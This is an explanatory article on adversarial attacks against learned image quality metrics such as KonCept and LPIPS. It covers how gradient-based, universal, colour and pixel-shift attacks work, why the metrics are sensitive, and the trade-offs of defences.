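# Adversarial attacks on learned image quality metrics and the defences tested against them

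## What is a learned image quality metric, and what counts as an attack on it?

An image quality metric is a function that takes an image, or a pair of images, and returns a score meant to match human judgement of quality or similarity. Engineers use these metrics to compare compression methods, tune software that sharpens or enlarges photographs, and sort large image collections, because asking people every time is slow and expensive. Most new metrics are neural networks that learn the score from examples of human judgement. They agree with people better than the earlier hand-written formulas, but like other neural networks, they are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In such an attack, someone computes a very slight change to the pixels that shifts the score a long way while the picture looks the same to a person. One of the first attacks on quality metrics, according to *Robustness as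 Architecture* (2025), dates from 2022 and used a single noise pattern that raised the score of almost any image it was added to.

### From human ratings to a score

KonCept512, usually shortened to KonCept, is a typical learned metric and a frequent target in attack experiments. Hosu, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *KonIQ-10k*, first had crowd workers rate 10,073 photographs from a public archive on a five-point scale from bad (1) to excellent (5). They screened the workers with test pictures that eleven freelance photographers had already rated, and kept 1,459 of the 2,302 who took part. Every photograph received at least 120 usable ratings. They rescaled each worker's ratings to a common scale from 1 to 100, then averaged the ratings for each photograph to get its mean opinion score (MOS).

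An MOS depends on the taste of the people who gave the ratings. Crowd raters marked down some test pictures for their blurred backgrounds, while professionals saw the blur as an artistic effect.

Hosu and colleagues then took InceptionResNetV2, a network that other researchers had trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They removed the layers that name the object and kept the body, which turns an image into 1,536 numbers describing its visual features. On top they added a regression head with three layers of 2,048, 1,024 and 256 units, followed by a single unit that outputs the predicted MOS. They trained the body and head together on 7,058 photographs, adjusting the weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and real MOS. Rated photographs are scarce, and seven thousand are few for a network with about 60 million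 parameters. Starting with a body that already responds to edges, textures and objects reduces how much the network has to learn from them.

### Measuring agreement with people

Researchers usually judge a metric by whether it puts images in the same order as people do. The standard measure is Spearman's rank correlation coefficient (SROCC), which is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact reversal. Without ties, the formula for *n* images is

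$$\text{SROCC} = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between an image's rank by MOS and its rank by the metric. Take five invented images:

| Image | MOS | Metric's score | Rank by MOS | Rank by metric | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 78 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 71 | 80 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 55 | 52 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 40 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 23 | 35 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

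The squared differences add up to 4, so SROCC is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. If an attacker raises the score of E, the worst picture, from 35 to 90, E moves to first place, the squared differences add up to 22, and SROCC falls to −0.1. But if the attacker raises all five scores by 15 points, SROCC stays at 0.8 because the order is unchanged. Ma, Volkov and colleagues (2018), in *An Universal Image Attractiveness Ranking Framework*, chose SROCC because rescaling the scores does not affect it. This is useful for comparing metrics that use different scales, but it also means that SROCC cannot detect an attack that raises every score by the same amount.

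In 2019 KonCept reached a rank correlation with human scores (SROCC) of 0.921 on 2,015 photographs held back from training, and 0.825 on a separate collection called LIVE in the Wild. Hosu and colleagues calculated that the first figure is about as good as the average of nine human ratings per image. Two shallower networks they trained from scratch on the same dataset scored 0.604 and 0.572. In *Guardians of Image Quality* (2024), Gushchin, Abud and colleagues chose KonCept as one of two metrics for their experiments with adversarial training (training on attacked images) because it correlates highly with human scores and is highly vulnerable to attack.

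### With and without a reference

KonCept is a no-reference metric, which means its only input is the image being judged. A full-reference metric also takes an undistorted original and measures how much the judged image differs from it. No-reference metrics have more uses because most images on the internet have no undistorted original available.

The best-known learned full-reference metric is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, trained it on forced choices instead of MOS. People saw a small patch of an image and two distorted versions, and picked the version closer to the original. To compare a patch *x* with a distorted version *x*₀, LPIPS runs both through a network pretrained on another task and compares the activations inside:

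$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\|w_l\odot(\hat y^l_{hw}-\hat y^l_{0hw})\right\|_2^2$$

Here *ŷ* is the list of activations at one position in layer *l*, scaled to unit length, and *H* and *W* are the layer's height and width. The weights *w* set how much each channel counts. The formula averages the squared differences over positions, then sums the results across layers. Identical patches get a distance of 0, so lower is better. In the simplest version, training changes only the channel weights (1,472 for VGG) and leaves the network frozen.

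In those 2018 tests, a human judge agreed with other judges 73.9% of the time. Three pretrained networks, before any tuning on the new judgements, agreed with people 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, against 63.1% to 63.8% for the older formulas. Most of the advantage therefore came from features the networks had already learned. Agreeing more often with people did not protect LPIPS from attack. Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, pointed out that some benchmarks for image enlargement still used LPIPS as their main measure after other researchers had shown that attacks work on it.

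### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write *f* for a no-reference metric, *x* for the original image and *x′* for the altered one. An attack that aims to raise the score looks for

$$\max_{x'} f(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{dist}(x,x')\le\varepsilon$$

The attacker looks for the image with the highest score among all images within a distance ε of the original. *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics* (2024) uses this form, and counts an attack as successful if the score goes up while the visual quality does not. To lower the score, the attacker reverses the sign of the objective. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models* (2024) covers both directions by maximising the absolute change |*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*)|. For a full-reference metric, the attacker alters the judged image and leaves the reference unchanged. An attack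 meant to make an image rate better under LPIPS has to lower the score, because lower LPIPS values mean greater similarity to the reference.

The formula doesn't require bad intent. A developer who trains an image-enlarging network to get the best possible score from a quality metric is solving much the same problem, usually without a limit on distance. Gushchin and colleagues note that such training can produce visible artefacts.

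### How large a change the attacker may make

The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. Most studies apply it to each pixel value separately. A colour image stores three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel (red, green and blue), and a budget of 2/255 means that none of these numbers may change by more than 2. This is a limit on the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation, which is the largest change to any single number in the image.

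Such a limit also guarantees a minimum for the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), an old full-reference formula that expresses the average squared error in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MSE is the mean of the squared differences between the two images, and a higher PSNR means a closer match. If no value changes by more than *k* steps, no squared difference exceeds *k*², so MSE is at most *k*² and PSNR is at least 20 log₁₀(255/*k*). This minimum is 42.1 dB for *k* = 2, 36.1 dB for *k* = 4 and 30.1 dB for *k* = 8. PSNR equals the minimum exactly when the attack changes every value by the full *k* steps.

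The other common budget limits the Euclidean (ℓ2) norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An image of 512 × 384 pixels, the size KonCept takes, holds 589,824 values, and the square root of that is 768. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value by 2/255 therefore gives a Euclidean norm of 768 × 2/255, or about 6.0, and changing every value by 8/255 gives about 24.1. Turning twelve pixels from black to white and leaving the rest untouched also gives a norm of 6, but it looks quite different from faint noise over the whole picture.

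Neither budget measures what people notice. Zhang and colleagues give the familiar counterexample of blur, which people see at once even though its Euclidean size is small. Visibility also depends on where the change falls. *Robustness as Architecture* describes a 2022 attack in which Korhonen and You used an edge-detecting filter to steer the distortion into textured areas, where it is harder to see.

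Gushchin and colleagues call an attack restricted if it keeps the perturbation within a norm limit of this kind, and unrestricted if it does not. An unrestricted attack may recolour a photograph or change its content, and the result can look natural even though the pixel values have changed a lot. Some attacks fall between the two categories. Gushchin and colleagues tested a recolouring attack whose result they kept close to the original using SSIM, a hand-written formula for structural similarity, instead of a norm. Another of their attacks could change only a fixed number of pixels.

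### What the attacker knows

A white-box attack uses the metric's gradients, which give the direction and rate at which the score would change if each pixel value changed slightly. The attacker therefore knows whether to raise or lower each of the 589,824 values. Computing the gradients requires a copy of the model, which is easy to get for the many metrics with public code and weights. Black-box attackers don't have the gradients. Some can submit images and see the scores, while those with no access must build an attack on a different metric and hope it also works on the target.

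Black-box attacks, which work without gradients, need much more computation than white-box ones. In their 2024 tests, Gushchin and colleagues used nine white-box attacks and five black-box ones, and to limit computation they ran the black-box attacks on 50 images instead of the full 1,000.

### Why a quality metric is not a classifier

Researchers first studied adversarial attacks on classifiers, networks that assign an image to a category. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it moves the image across a decision boundary, changing the output from "cat" to "dog", for example. A quality metric has no such boundary because it returns a number on a continuous scale. A rise of half a point is technically an error but a negligible one, so researchers have to decide how large a change counts as a successful attack.

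*Exploring Vulnerabilities of No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models* (2024) solves this by setting a score boundary. An attack that raises the score succeeds at level γ if it covers more than a fraction γ of the distance between the image's original score and the highest MOS in the dataset. With a top MOS of 100 and γ = 0.5, an image that starts at 40 has to score above 70, and one that starts at 20 has to score above 60. Raising γ step by step shows how far the attack can push each image's score. The convention is workable, but the choice of γ is arbitrary, and two studies that use different values will report different success rates for the same attack.

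Adding visible noise to a photograph of a cat does not change its correct label, but it does change its correct quality score, because people rate noisy images lower. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks Against Image Quality Assessment Models* (2024) concludes that attacking a quality metric is harder than attacking a classifier, because the attacker has to preserve the look of the image as well as its content.

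It also makes defence harder. Suppose a photograph has an MOS of 70 and the metric also scores it 70. An attack raises the score to 85, but adds just enough visible noise that people would now rate the picture 62. The error is 23 points, although the score rose by only 15. A defence that returns the score to 70 appears to work perfectly, but the score is still 8 points too high.

Papers disagree about whether the human score stays the same within the budget. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models* explicitly assumes that it does. Gushchin and colleagues reject this assumption for the images that adversarial training produces. They write that these images look worse, so the old labels are inaccurate, and that collecting new ratings for them is impractical. Their budgets there were 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The assumption seems safe enough at 2/255, where PSNR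 cannot fall below 42.1 dB, but it is doubtful at 8/255, especially for pictures with smooth areas such as a clear sky. An attack that raises the score is easier to judge than one that lowers it. Faint noise rarely improves a photograph, so any large rise is almost certainly false, whereas part of a fall may reflect a real loss of quality.

### Who gains from a false score

Public benchmarks rank image-processing methods by their metric scores, so an entrant who exploits a weakness in the metric can rank higher without producing better pictures. Developers of codecs, the programs that compress video, have a similar incentive, and the encoder libaom has a setting that raises its score on VMAF, a widely used learned video metric. Antsiferova and colleagues add that the codecs leading on VMAF in a 2021 comparison were not the ones viewers preferred. The 2025 version of *Guardians of Image Quality*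 notes that websites that use quality scores to choose which photographs to feature are also exposed.

Image search is the third motive these papers regularly give, with Microsoft's Bing as the example. Antsiferova and colleagues cite a 2013 Bing post to support the claim that Bing's developers used image quality as one feature among others. Gushchin and colleagues make the stronger claim that Bing uses quality metrics to rank its results. The post supports the first claim. In *A Behind the Scenes Look at How Bing is Improving* (August 2013; see Microsoft, 2013), Shum and Merchant wrote that "Relevance being equal, Bing prefers high quality images to low quality images", and mentioned contrast, lighting and composition. But their only evidence was a comparison of image resolutions with Google's, and they named no learned quality metric.

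Later Microsoft sources indicate that Bing did come to use a learned score in image search, though it measures attractiveness, which includes subject and composition as well as technical quality. The first of these sources, *Assessing Image Quality* by Pedersen and Wang, appeared a few months later and described machine learning models that select the best-looking images from signals such as colour and the position of objects. In 2018 Ma and colleagues reported that a neural network trained on people's choices between images shown side by side had improved the results of a commercial search engine. In September 2021 Bing announced the third version of its "Aesthetic model" and named that network as the second. None of these sources reports that anyone has manipulated the score. If Bing still uses quality only to choose between equally relevant images, as it did in 2013, a falsely high score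 would help an image outrank equally relevant ones but do little for an image that does not fit the search.

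## Why can a small change to an image move the score so far?

An image file holds hundreds of thousands of numbers, and an attacker can change all of them at once. Changing one number slightly barely affects the score, but an attacker who knows which way to push each one can make the tiny effects add up. It is less clear why trained metrics react so strongly to invisible changes, and some proposed explanations have much more evidence than others.

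### Adding up tiny effects

Write *g*ᵢ for the gradient at pixel value *i*. For a small perturbation δ, the new score is roughly the old score plus the effect of each change:

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Under a per-pixel limit ε, the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately. The largest effect available from value *i* is ε|*g*ᵢ|, and the attacker gets it by raising the value by ε where the gradient is positive and lowering it by ε where the gradient is negative. The largest possible change in score is therefore about

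$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|\approx\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$$

The first theorem in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models* relates how far a small change to an image can move the score to the sum of the absolute values of the score's gradient. The sum runs over every value in the image, so it can be large even when the gradient is tiny everywhere.

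As an invented example, suppose a metric scores images from 0 to 100, and an image has KonCept's input size (589,824 values), with pixel values from 0 to 1. If every gradient has a size of 0.01 points, changing one value by 2/255 moves the score by less than a ten-thousandth of a point. Changing all of them by 2/255, each in the worst direction, moves it by 589,824 × 0.01 × 2/255, or about 46 points.

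If every change keeps the same size but has a random sign, most of the effects cancel out, and the typical shift is only √589,824 = 768 times the effect of a single value, or about 0.06 points. Both perturbations have a PSNR of 42.1 dB, but the one with chosen signs moves the score 768 times as far as the one with random signs, so a metric can look stable when someone tests it with random noise. The ratio equals the square root of the number of values only if all the gradients are the same size. If they follow a bell curve around zero, it drops to about 613.

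A gradient of 0.01 is plausible. In 2024, *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models* reported a one-step attack on four no-reference metrics that changed each pixel value by at most 0.005. The root-mean-square shift in score ranged from 15.5 points for MANIQA to 48.1 points for LinearityIQA, on a 100-point scale. Dividing each shift by 0.005 and by the network's number of input values gives an average gradient of roughly 0.009 to 0.025 points per value, assuming that pixel values ran from 0 to 1.

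### Where the estimate fails

The formula assumes that the score changes linearly with the pixel values, which holds only close to the original image. As the image changes, units inside the network switch on or off and the gradients change with them, so moving the pixels in a direction that raised the score at first may later lower it. Pixel values already at 0 or 255 can also move in only one direction.

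An experiment from the same 2024 work shows how quickly the slope can change. The researchers trained a metric called DBCNN with a penalty on large gradients (gradient norm regularisation). They estimated the gradients by shifting the image a short distance and measuring how much the score changed. With a distance of 0.01, the rank correlation between the metric's scores before and after an attack was 0.20. With a distance of 0.1, it was −0.38, slightly worse than with no penalty. The researchers attributed this to the estimate no longer matching the gradient at the image itself when the distance is larger.

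To avoid this problem, attackers take a small step, recompute the gradients and repeat, while keeping the total change within a set limit. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, compared this with a single large step. They used 12,227 sets of three images (a reference and two distorted versions) for which all the human judges had picked the same version as closer to the reference. They then altered that version to try to make the metric rate the other one as closer. A single step of up to about 6.4/255 reversed 64% of the correct judgements made by one variant of LPIPS. Up to 30 small steps, with a total limit of about 3.8/255, reversed 78%.

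Plain Euclidean distance gave the opposite result, with 39% for the single step and 24% for the small ones. Pushing every value further from the reference increases a Euclidean distance most directly, and that direction stays the same throughout, so recomputing it doesn't help. The single step does better because its limit is larger. Repeated steps help against a learned metric because its gradients keep changing.

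### Maximum differentiation competition

Researchers were using gradients to find a metric's mistakes well before anyone attacked learned ones. Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, wanted to compare two metrics without collecting huge numbers of ratings. Their method keeps the score of one metric fixed and searches for two images that the other metric rates as differently as possible:

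$$\max_{x,y}\; f_1(x)-f_1(y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_2(x)=f_2(y)=f_2(x_0)$$

Here *x*₀ is the starting image. People compare the two images in the pair, and if one is clearly better, *f*₂ is wrong, because it gave both the same score. The two metrics then swap roles.

Wang and Simoncelli introduced the idea with a bright square on a darker background. In one model, perceived contrast depends on the difference in brightness between the two. In the other, it depends on that difference divided by the background brightness. As an example with invented numbers, brightness can run from 10 to 100, and the initial image has a background of 20 and a square of 40. If the difference stays at 20, the most extreme images are a background of 10 with a square of 30 and a background of 80 with a square of 100. Their contrasts are 2 and 0.25 under the ratio model but equal under the difference model.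 If viewers see clearly stronger contrast in one of the two images, that single comparison refutes the difference model.

For photographs they had to search numerically. They compared MSE with SSIM, starting from a photograph with added random noise. At each step they computed the gradients of both metrics, *g*₁ for the one held fixed and *g*₂ for the one being pushed, and removed from *g*₂ the part that would change the fixed metric:

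$$G=g_2-\frac{g_2^{\top}g_1}{g_1^{\top}g_1}\,g_1$$

They moved the image along *G*, corrected any small drift in the fixed score, and repeated until the other score stopped changing. Of two images with the same MSE, one could look close to the original while the other was missing much of its structure. Five people judged 200 pairs made this way from ten photographs at ten noise levels. At medium and high noise levels, the viewers found pairs with equal MSE much easier to tell apart than pairs with equal SSIM, so SSIM was the better metric in this test.

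An adversarial attack runs nearly the same search as the 2008 method, with human perception in place of the fixed metric. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) explain this connection in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*. In practice, the attacker substitutes a pixel limit or a full-reference metric for human perception. Antsiferova and colleagues turned the 2008 method into an attack by holding MSE fixed while raising the target metric's score.

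Researchers in the two fields interpret the results differently, though. At the lowest noise levels, Wang and Simoncelli's pairs looked identical and people could only guess between them, so those pairs could not refute the fixed metric. An attacker would want exactly those pairs if their scores were far apart. The terms can also be confusing, because *Quantifying Visual Image Quality* (2021) calls the fixed metric the "defender" and the metric whose score moves the "attacker", whereas in an adversarial attack the metric whose score moves is the victim.

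Researchers still use the method on new metrics. In 2023, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* used it to compare LPIPS with a new metric, LASI, and found that they failed differently, with smoother artefacts for LPIPS. *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (2025) ran the search at PSNR levels from 30 dB down to 10 dB. All of those distortions are larger than a budget of 8/255 allows.

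Wang and Simoncelli warned that the search can get stuck before it finds the worst pair. Finding a pair that people can tell apart refutes a metric, but failing to find one does not prove the metric correct. Likewise, a failed attack does not show that a metric is robust.

### Why the gradients are large to begin with

The sum of gradients shows how a large shift can happen, but not why training produces metrics with such large gradients. Part of the explanation is that layers in the network can amplify a change as it passes through them. *Robustness as Architecture* describes this using a layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a change in its input. Twenty layers in a row, each with a norm of 1.2, could enlarge a change by up to 38 times, though only if each layer's output pointed in the direction that the next one stretches most. This still doesn't explain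 why training leaves the layers with such norms.

#### Small rating datasets

People have rated only a tiny fraction of possible images. LIVE, a database researchers used to test SSIM before 2008, holds 779 distorted versions of 29 photographs, with damage from compression, noise, blur and transmission errors. KonIQ-10k and PaQ-2-PiQ, which came later, are larger, with about 10,000 and 40,000 images, but their images also have only ordinary flaws. A metric trained only on these images has no examples from which to learn how to score a computed perturbation.

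A shortage of training data is a plausible cause, but the case for it is mostly a counting argument. Wang and Simoncelli observe that one sample for every combination of high and low pixel values would require 2ᴺ images for *N* pixels. For a greyscale patch of 16 × 16 pixels, that number has 78 digits, so no dataset will ever cover the space. Classifiers trained on more than a million labelled photographs are also vulnerable, so a shortage of data cannot be the whole cause. *Active Fine-Tuning from gMAD Examples Improves Blind Image Quality Assessment* (2020) comes closest to a test, and reports that further training on a metric's own failures improves it. Those failures came from a variant of maximum differentiation that picks pairs from a pool of existing images, so the result is evidence about ordinary mistakes rather than attacks. A direct test would train the same metric on rating sets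 of different sizes and attack each version.

#### Features inherited from classifiers

KonCept and many other metrics start from a network trained to recognise objects, so they may inherit its weaknesses. In the 2024 experiments in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models*, perturbations computed on ResNet50, a network first designed for object recognition, also moved the scores of other models. The typical shift was 13.7 and 14.8 points for two metrics built on ResNet-family networks, against 6.5 and 7.8 points for two built on other designs. This pattern is consistent with inherited weaknesses, but the evidence is thin because it covers only four metrics, which also differ in other ways.

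Attacks can also work on metrics that have no inherited features. In 2022, Zhang, Li and colleagues attacked four no-reference metrics. Two were deep networks, but BRISQUE uses hand-designed statistics of natural images, and CORNIA uses a codebook of image features learned without a deep network. They fooled all four with altered images that people confirmed looked the same as the originals. An image that fooled one metric did not fool the others, which suggests that each had its own weaknesses. This contrasts with the transfer between metrics reported in 2024. The difference may be because the 2022 test covered four very different designs and kept only changes that people could not see, but this is a guess.

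#### No reference image

*Robustness as Architecture* states that attacks exploit the missing reference, and Antsiferova and colleagues also describe no-reference metrics as more vulnerable. The intuition is that a metric with access to the original can at least measure how far the image has moved from it. Antsiferova and colleagues say that PSNR is hard to cheat because any changed pixel lowers it. This is true if the attacker starts from the original. If the image is already distorted, moving a pixel back towards its original value raises PSNR, but it also brings the image closer to the original.

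Having a reference image does not by itself protect a learned metric. The many-step attack by Ghildyal and Liu reversed between 21% and nearly all of the correct judgements, depending on the learned full-reference metric. Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026) report in *BiRQA* that, before they applied their defence, rank correlations with human scores were only 0.30 to 0.57 under white-box attack. The lack of a reference therefore cannot be the only cause, but these results do not show how much a reference helps. Measuring that would require attacking the same network with and without a reference, under the same budget.

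### A metric cannot simply ignore small changes

A quality metric, unlike a classifier, has to react to faint noise, so making its gradients smaller to resist attacks can make it less accurate. Zhang, Li and colleagues show a photograph before and after an attack on BRISQUE with a budget of 8/255. The attack leaves the content intact but adds visible noise that makes the picture look worse, so a metric should not give both versions the same score.

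Suppose that compression changes each pixel value by at most 8 on a 0–255 scale and that people rate the result 6 points lower. An accurate metric must then lower its score by 6 points. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can make the same change, so a metric that is accurate on this image cannot guarantee that attacks within that budget will shift its score by less than 6 points. A defence that kept the score fixed for every change within 8/255 would make the metric miss the compression damage.

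The conflict does not justify a shift of 46 points, though. By the straight-line estimate, a fall of 6 points within 8/255 needs a sum of absolute gradients of at least 6 ÷ (8/255), or about 191. In the invented example above, the sum was 5,898, about thirty times as much. A real metric needs more than the minimum because it has to respond to many kinds of damage, each with its own pattern of pixel changes. The first-order effects of random noise mostly cancel, so a metric has to detect noise another way, such as by measuring how much neighbouring pixels differ. Even so, attackers seem to exploit far more sensitivity than a metric needs.

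Nobody has yet removed this excess sensitivity without making the metric less accurate. In 2024, *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models* reported that penalising large gradients in a metric called HyperIQA cut the typical shift under a one-step attack from 19.2 to 7.9 points, but also lowered the rank correlation with human scores on unaltered images from 0.899 to 0.859. In 2025, *Robustness as Architecture* reported a smaller drop in correlation for LinearityIQA with the same method, from 0.926 to 0.904. These figures may understate the loss of accuracy, because the photographs in a rating set differ widely in quality, and a metric could stop responding to faint compression damage and still rank most of them correctly.

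## How does an attacker who knows the model change its score?

An attacker with a copy of the metric can compute the gradient of its score with respect to the image's pixels, then use it to adjust the pixels in small steps that raise or lower the score. Most white-box attacks on quality metrics modify this procedure to make the changes harder to see or to save time.

### Following the gradient

The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2015 as an attack on classifiers. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the score:

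$$x'=x+\varepsilon\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla f(x))$$

The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient before each one:

$$x_{t+1}=\text{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla f(x_t))\big)$$

The clip operation pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original. Suppose a pixel has a value of 120, with an ε of 4 and a step of 1, and its gradient is positive for five rounds and then turns negative. The value rises to 124 over the first four rounds. The clip keeps it at 124 in the fifth, and it drops to 123 in the sixth. All the other values in the image move at the same time.

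Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same procedure with a random starting point inside the limit. Antsiferova and colleagues considered the two so similar that they left PGD out of their experiments. Researchers use the name loosely. For example, the attack that Ghildyal and Liu call PGD starts from the unaltered image. A variant with momentum, MI-FGSM, adds a share of the earlier gradients to each new one, so one unusual gradient doesn't immediately reverse the direction.

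Each step requires one forward pass through the metric to get the score and one backward pass to get the gradient, so ten steps take about ten times as much computation as one. After the last step, the attacker has to round the result because an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, and rounding can erase the smallest changes.

### Hiding the changes

Korhonen and You's 2022 attack uses a mask to steer the noise into textured areas. As Antsiferova and colleagues describe it, a pair of 3 × 3 Sobel filters measures how quickly the image changes horizontally and vertically around each pixel. The resulting mask has high values at edges and in texture, and values near zero in smooth areas. The attacker multiplies the gradient by this mask before each step. This works only if the size of the step depends on the size of the gradient, because multiplying by a positive number doesn't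 change the gradient's sign. In a picture with little texture, the mask leaves few pixels for the attacker to change.

The 2022 attack by Zhang and colleagues drops the fixed limit and searches for a good trade between a large error and a small visible difference:

$$\max_x\; -D(x,x_0)+\lambda\,(f(x)-q_0)^2$$

*D* is a full-reference metric that estimates how different the altered image looks from the original *x*₀, and *q*₀ is the original's MOS. A larger λ gives more weight to the squared error and usually makes the change easier to see. Zhang and colleagues avoided a fixed limit on *D* because the same value can mean a visible change in one image and an invisible one in another, so each image would need its own limit. A search with a fixed limit also seemed to converge very slowly, and it tends to make the change as large as the limit allows. Because the error is squared, the search can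 raise or lower the score. Zhang and colleagues found it easier to raise the scores of poor images and lower those of good ones.

No formula reliably predicts which changes people will notice, so the researchers tested the altered images on people. They took twelve photographs with ordinary damage such as blur and compression, and attacked four no-reference metrics using four choices of *D*. For each combination they made 32 versions with different values of λ, for a total of 6,144 altered images. Fifteen people compared altered images with their originals, seeing each image for one second, and said whether the two looked different. An altered image passed if participants failed to tell it from the original 75% of the time. From the versions that passed, the researchers kept the one whose score changed most.

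They then computed the rank correlation with human scores for the twelve originals and their twelve altered copies together, giving each copy the same MOS as its original. The correlation fell from 0.92 to between 0.10 and 0.20 for BRISQUE, depending on *D*, and from 0.93 to between −0.10 and −0.18 for the deep network UNIQUE. A correlation near zero can result from random scoring, but also from a metric that ranks the originals correctly and the copies in exactly the reverse order over the same range of scores. Nearly all the pixel changes were smaller than 4/255.

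The study provides unusually good evidence that the attacks were invisible, because most other studies rely on a limit on pixel changes or on the researchers' own inspection. However, it used only twelve photographs, viewed under one laboratory's conditions.

### Making the attack fast

Zhang and colleagues used two hundred steps per image, which is too slow for cheating in a video benchmark, where speed counts and every second of video holds dozens of frames. An attacker can instead compute a reusable perturbation in advance. Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin (2022), in *Universal Perturbation Attack on Differentiable No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, trained one perturbation for each of seven metrics, including KonCept, and added it to the frames of high-definition videos before compression. The attacker needs the metric's gradients only during training, and each attack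 afterwards is a single addition.

Antsiferova and colleagues describe three ways to compute a universal perturbation. The attacker can average the one-step perturbations of many training images, optimise a single pattern directly on batches of images, or train a network to turn random noise into a pattern and save one of its outputs.

A universal pattern can't adapt to the image, so it adds as much noise to a clear sky, where people notice it, as to gravel. The same three researchers tried to fix this with a network that generates a new perturbation for each image in a single pass. *Fast Adversarial CNN-based Perturbation Attack on No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (2023) describes this attack, FACPA, as much faster than iterative attacks and more effective than universal perturbations.

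Their next attack goes back to using the metric's gradient, but only once per frame. Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin (2024), in *IOI*, call it the Invisible One-Iteration attack. It begins with a large FGSM step and then removes the parts of the perturbation that people would see most easily:

1. A Fourier transform splits the original and the perturbed image into wave patterns. The attack takes the patterns that are strongest in the original (7% of them for images, 5% for video) directly from the original. In photographs these are mostly the broad areas of light and dark.
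2. A weight map measures how much the pixel values vary within each 3 × 3 window, relative to their average. Where the variation is very low, the weight is zero.
3. The attack adds the remaining, finer part of the perturbation in proportion to the weights.

If *H* stands for the finer part of an image, *x*ᵖ for the image after the FGSM step and *w* for the weights, the final change is

$$x'-x=w\,\big(H(x^p)-H(x)\big)$$

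Shumitskaya and colleagues compared IOI with eight earlier attacks in 2024. They gave every attack one step per image and adjusted its strength until it raised the score as much as IOI did, or until more strength stopped helping. They then measured how much each attack damaged the image. On 1,000 images, the average gain was 7.7% of the metric's range. For HyperIQA, SSIM between the attacked image and the original was 0.95 with IOI, 0.75 with plain FGSM, 0.63 with FACPA and 0.55 with the universal perturbation.

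A video test compared attacks on a metric called PaQ-2-PiQ, using twelve three-second clips. The attacks raised the metric's score by 15.3% on average, and 685 people chose the better-looking clip from pairs. On a scale computed from these choices, the IOI attack scored 2.97, the next best attack 2.16, FGSM 1.95, FACPA 0.87 and the universal perturbation 0.19.

The one-step rule favours IOI. It reduces Zhang and colleagues' attack to plain FGSM, because the altered image is still identical to the original at the first step and *D* has no gradient there. With 20 steps, most of the iterative attacks gave almost the same image quality as IOI. IOI's main advantage is its speed, about eight frames per second on a Tesla T4 graphics card. Spreading the steps across a video's frames also helped on one test clip, where a single step on every frame raised the average score more than ten steps on every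 tenth frame, in the same computing time.

"Invisible" is also too strong a description of IOI's changes. Its images had an average PSNR of about 33.5 dB, so some changes must have exceeded 4/255. The changes are fairly large but well hidden. Viewers preferred IOI's clips to other attacked clips, but that doesn't prove they would miss the changes when comparing a clip with the original.

### Changing colours and moving pixels

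Some attacks change an image's colours instead of adding noise. cAdv, which Gushchin and colleagues tested, uses gradients to steer a recolouring model towards colours that raise the score. Suppose it adds 30 to the red value of every pixel in a lawn, making the grass slightly yellower. That change is almost four times what a limit of 8/255 allows, but the lawn still looks natural, and someone without the original has no reason to suspect anything.

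The attack stAdv moves pixels instead. It gives each pixel *p* a small displacement, (*u*, *v*), and computes the new image by blending neighbouring pixels wherever a displacement falls between them. Gradients show how to change the displacements to shift the metric's score. To keep the picture from looking warped, the attack also penalises differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels:

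$$L_{\text{flow}}=\sum_p\sum_{q\in N(p)}\sqrt{(u_p-u_q)^2+(v_p-v_q)^2}$$

*N*(*p*) is the set of four pixels next to *p*. The penalty is zero when the whole image moves by the same amount, however far, and high when one small area is stretched, which roughly matches what people notice.

A limit on changes to pixel values is a poor measure of displacement. At a sharp edge between black and white, moving the image by half a pixel changes the values from 0 or 255 to about 128. The ℓ∞ norm of that change is about 128/255, sixteen times the common limit of 8/255, although hardly anyone would see the shift. If a study finds no successful attack within 8/255, that is therefore little evidence that a metric resists such shifts. Gushchin and colleagues nevertheless kept an ℓ∞ limit for stAdv, which restricts how far the attack can move a sharp edge.

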